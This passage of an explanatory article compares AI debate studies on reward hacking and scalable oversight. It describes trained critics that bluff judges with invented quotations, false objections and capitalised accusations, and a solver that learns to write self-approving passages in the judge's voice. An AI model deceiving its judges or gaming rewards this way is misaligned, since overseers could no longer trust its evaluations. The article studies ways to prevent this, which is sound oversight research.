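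In their account of their study of debate and reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend a dishonest critic on similar grounds. When they deploy the model, they keep only the first solution and discard the critiques. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a critic may lie if its attacks make the solver more accurate and better aligned.

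Their early runs show the limit of this defence. When critiques had no length cap, the solver's accuracy collapsed. A solver can learn despite some false objections, but too many can stop it from learning.

### What a word limit changed

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The solver's accuracy then rose and stayed near its peak, closing about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

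The critic prevented the solver from writing passages that approved its own solution. In the comparison without a critic, the solver learned to write them in the voice of the judge or of an imagined critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic and a word limit, the solver stopped using these tricks, although it still took shortcuts. The critic sometimes identified steps the solver had skipped, and this convinced the judge. At other times the critic objected to the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These objections occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

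The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. One prompt instructed it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Another instructed a critic that had found no error not to suggest that the solution was correct, since it might have missed something. It was instead to direct the judge to the part that deserved the most attention. A critic following this second prompt would come close to raising unspecified doubt. Critics under both prompts often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because they were rewarded only when the solver lost votes.

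Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Critics then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge was easy to sway. The critics made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and put their accusations in capitals.

The judge's instructions included a small burden of proof. The judge had to rule a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it in full, and the judge decided what counted as advanced. A correct answer could therefore lose for citing a real theorem without proving it. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Their results also don't give a separate rate of false rejections, because they measure the judge's performance with a correlation that combines false rejections and false acceptances.

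### Critics that may agree

Elasky and colleagues do report the two errors separately. Their critic first decides whether it agrees with the proposed answer and then argues for its real opinion. They did not train the debaters. The table gives each error as a share of all cases, first when the judge heard only the proposer's defence and then when it also heard a critic:

| Debater and judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
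| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, visual puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, visual puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

Adding a critic did not increase false rejections in any pairing, but critics did object to correct answers in about 1% to 2% of all puzzle debates and 3% to 11% of all programming debates. When the answer was correct, the weakest critic objected about 16% of the time and the others under 5%.

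When critics were wrong, judges tended to follow them. In the later version of the study, Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, so the critic's influence doesn't explain the whole drop. The critics in this study seem to have made few false objections, but the judges offered little protection against the ones they did make.

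The later version also adds mathematics problems. Adding a critic to the proposer's defence raised the judge's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points for the gpt-oss pair, 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair, and 1.5 for the smaller Qwen pair, though the 1.5-point gain could be due to chance. The gpt-oss judge was just as accurate when given only the answer and no speeches, so for that pair the critic mostly made up for the accuracy lost by presenting the defence alone.

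Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments, objected that this protocol was not adversarial debate and sounded more like an elaborate grader. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial. The objection matters here because a critic with no reward for winning has no reason to attack a true argument. The July study and the DeepMind study rewarded critics for winning, and the critics in both stopped conceding.

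### Paying critics to agree, or leaving them untrained

Elasky and colleagues describe a reward that might preserve honest agreement in training. Debaters who disagree win or lose by the verdict, while those who agree receive nothing, or a penalty if both are wrong.

Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the critic believes the answer is correct. In a zero-sum debate, agreeing means a certain loss, so any objection with some chance of success is worth making. Under the proposed reward, agreeing scores 0, so a false objection is worth making only if the judge would uphold it more than half the time. That would be a large improvement with a judge who checks objections, but a judge who sides with mistaken critics about half the time would leave the critic nearly indifferent between agreeing honestly and making a false objection.

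A developer could instead leave the critic untrained, so that it never learns which false objections work. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment tested something close to this in 2026. They used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main debater. For each problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and up to 20 rebuttals of every critique. They then imitated training by selecting the arguments that a weaker judge scored best for each side.

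Adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Selecting the most effective critiques made no significant further difference. If this carried over to training, developers could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching it to deceive the judge.

There are reasons to doubt that it would. Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary experiments and did no better than with no critic. Selecting among samples also can't show a model learning one trick that works on every question, which is how the critics in the July study went wrong. Arcadia's estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from better critiques, and the researchers call the question open.

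### Penalties and final statements

The penalty for false critiques that the July researchers suggested must be larger when proposers can rarely expose them. Suppose a false critique turns a certain loss into an even chance of winning, which is worth 1 to the critic. If the proposer exposes 80% of false critiques, any penalty above 1.25 deters them. If the argument is so long that the proposer exposes only 2%, the penalty must be above 50.

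A penalty of 50 also deters honest critics. If the procedure wrongly condemns 5% of honest critiques, the average penalty per honest critique is 2.5, which is more than the 2 a critic gains by turning a certain loss into a certain win.

The same researchers also suggested having both sides make their final statements at the same time. This would prevent the back-stab, because the critic could no longer save its accusation until nobody can answer. It would not help with the two-turn protocol, where the critic has to read the solution before attacking it. Kenton and colleagues think the critic's main advantage there is that it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

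A rule requiring good faith would be broader. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael suggested that judges might credit arguments only from debaters who clearly follow agreed rules of engagement, with the opponent helping to enforce them. These rules could cover invented quotations and reversals in the last turn. But a debater who gives every step a 99% chance of being correct breaks no obvious rule, and an honest critic of an obfuscated argument has to do the same.

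### More rounds

The evidence suggests that whether extra rounds help depends on the judge and on who speaks last. Kenton and colleagues found that their weakened judge's verdicts stayed more reliable when the solver could rebut the critique. The solver's accuracy then nearly matched its accuracy with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Adding a rebuttal did not help with the normal judge. In its rebuttals, the solver also resorted to writing in capitals and making accusations.

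Arcadia found that a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals hardly mattered. For the pairings where a critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without a rebuttal in 94% to 99% of cases. In the July study, the extra exchange ended with the critic, and the weak judge deteriorated sharply under the four-turn protocol.

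A rebuttal helps most when the critic's objection is specific enough to refute. If the critic doubts 100 steps equally, the proposer can use an extra round to establish one of them, but the other 99 are still in doubt.

### Making the critic name a step

The rules could also require the critic to name the step it thinks is wrong and say why. This prevents the spread-out attack if a critic who names a sound step loses the debate. Specific criticism can also work well within a tight word limit. In one of the DeepMind debates, a critic limited to 100 words pointed out that the solver's minimum value was unattainable, and the judge ruled correctly.

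A critic can name a specific step in an argument and still be wrong about it, so naming the step helps only if the judge checks it. In one debate that Elasky and colleagues describe, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updates a counter, and said the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed to the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. In another debate, the critic worked out the right answer to a visual puzzle but then misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7.

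Specific false claims can also make a judge doubt true ones. Arcadia's critics had no private space to think, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge was suspicious of everything they said.

Requiring critics to name a false step most disadvantages honest critics of obfuscated arguments, because they can only guess which step is false. If the requirement is strict, it brings back the 2019 rule and the problem that the newer rules were meant to solve.

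One possible rule, which none of these researchers proposes, would let the critic spread its doubts across many steps but penalize them in full. The judge checks one step chosen at random and multiplies both debaters' scores by the number of steps. In the 100-step example, a critic who gives every step a 99% chance of being true scores about 1 point less than a defender who says 99.99% in each debate over a true argument. If one step is false, the critic still loses about 1 point in 99 debates out of 100, but it gains about 460 in the debate where the judge checks the false step. Its average gain is 3.6 points per debate, so the rule rewards valid doubt and penalizes false doubt.

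The rule is slow because the gains that provide evidence are rare and very large. It would take about 640 debates to distinguish the average gain of 3.6 from zero by two standard errors. That number grows in proportion to the length of the argument, reaching about 6.4 million debates for an argument with a million steps.

It also requires an extremely accurate judge. If the judge calls one true step in a hundred false, a sound 100-step argument produces the same pattern of scores as an argument with a single hidden error.
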